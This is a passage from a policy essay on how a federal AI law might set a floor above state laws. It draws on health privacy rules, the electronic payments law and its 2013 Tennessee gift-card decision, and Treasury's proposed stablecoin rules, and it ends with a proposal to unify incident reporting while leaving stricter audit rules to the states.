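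A federal floor is also harder to pass because companies would take on federal duties without the relief from state law that usually leads them to support a federal bill.

Someone must also decide which law is more protective. The health privacy rules make this easier because they call for comparing one provision at a time and define "more stringent" for each kind of provision. A limit on sharing records is more stringent if it allows less sharing, and a patient's right to see a record is more stringent if it gives more access.

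Such definitions would be harder to write for AI. Suppose a state required developers to publish their full test results for biological weapons risks, and a federal rule kept those results confidential. The state could argue that publication lets outside scientists catch mistakes, while federal officials could argue that secrecy keeps dangerous information from terrorists. Both would claim to protect the public, so the word "protective" would not be enough to settle the dispute.

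Congress could leave such questions to judges, but companies might wait years for an answer that an agency could give sooner. The federal law on electronic payments, which also sets a floor, lets a federal agency decide whether a state law conflicts with it. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this power against part of a Tennessee law that let businesses refuse gift cards earlier than federal law allowed. That comparison was easy, but in a harder case, an agency that opposed state regulation could use the same power to strike down laws that Congress meant to save.

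Treasury's proposed stablecoin rules suggest a compromise. Some state requirements would have to be identical to the federal ones, while states could adjust others (Alston & Bird, 2026). State bank supervisors want more room to exceed the federal standards. They have also asked that a state be treated as compliant if it follows the federal standard wherever the minimum is unclear (Dautner, 2026, *States aim to keep stablecoin purview*).

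An AI law could divide its duties in the same way. Congress could set a single deadline and form for incident reports, since there is little benefit in varying them by state, and let states set stricter rules for audits. A developer would then file one report for the whole country, but it might still have to pay for an audit that only Illinois requires.
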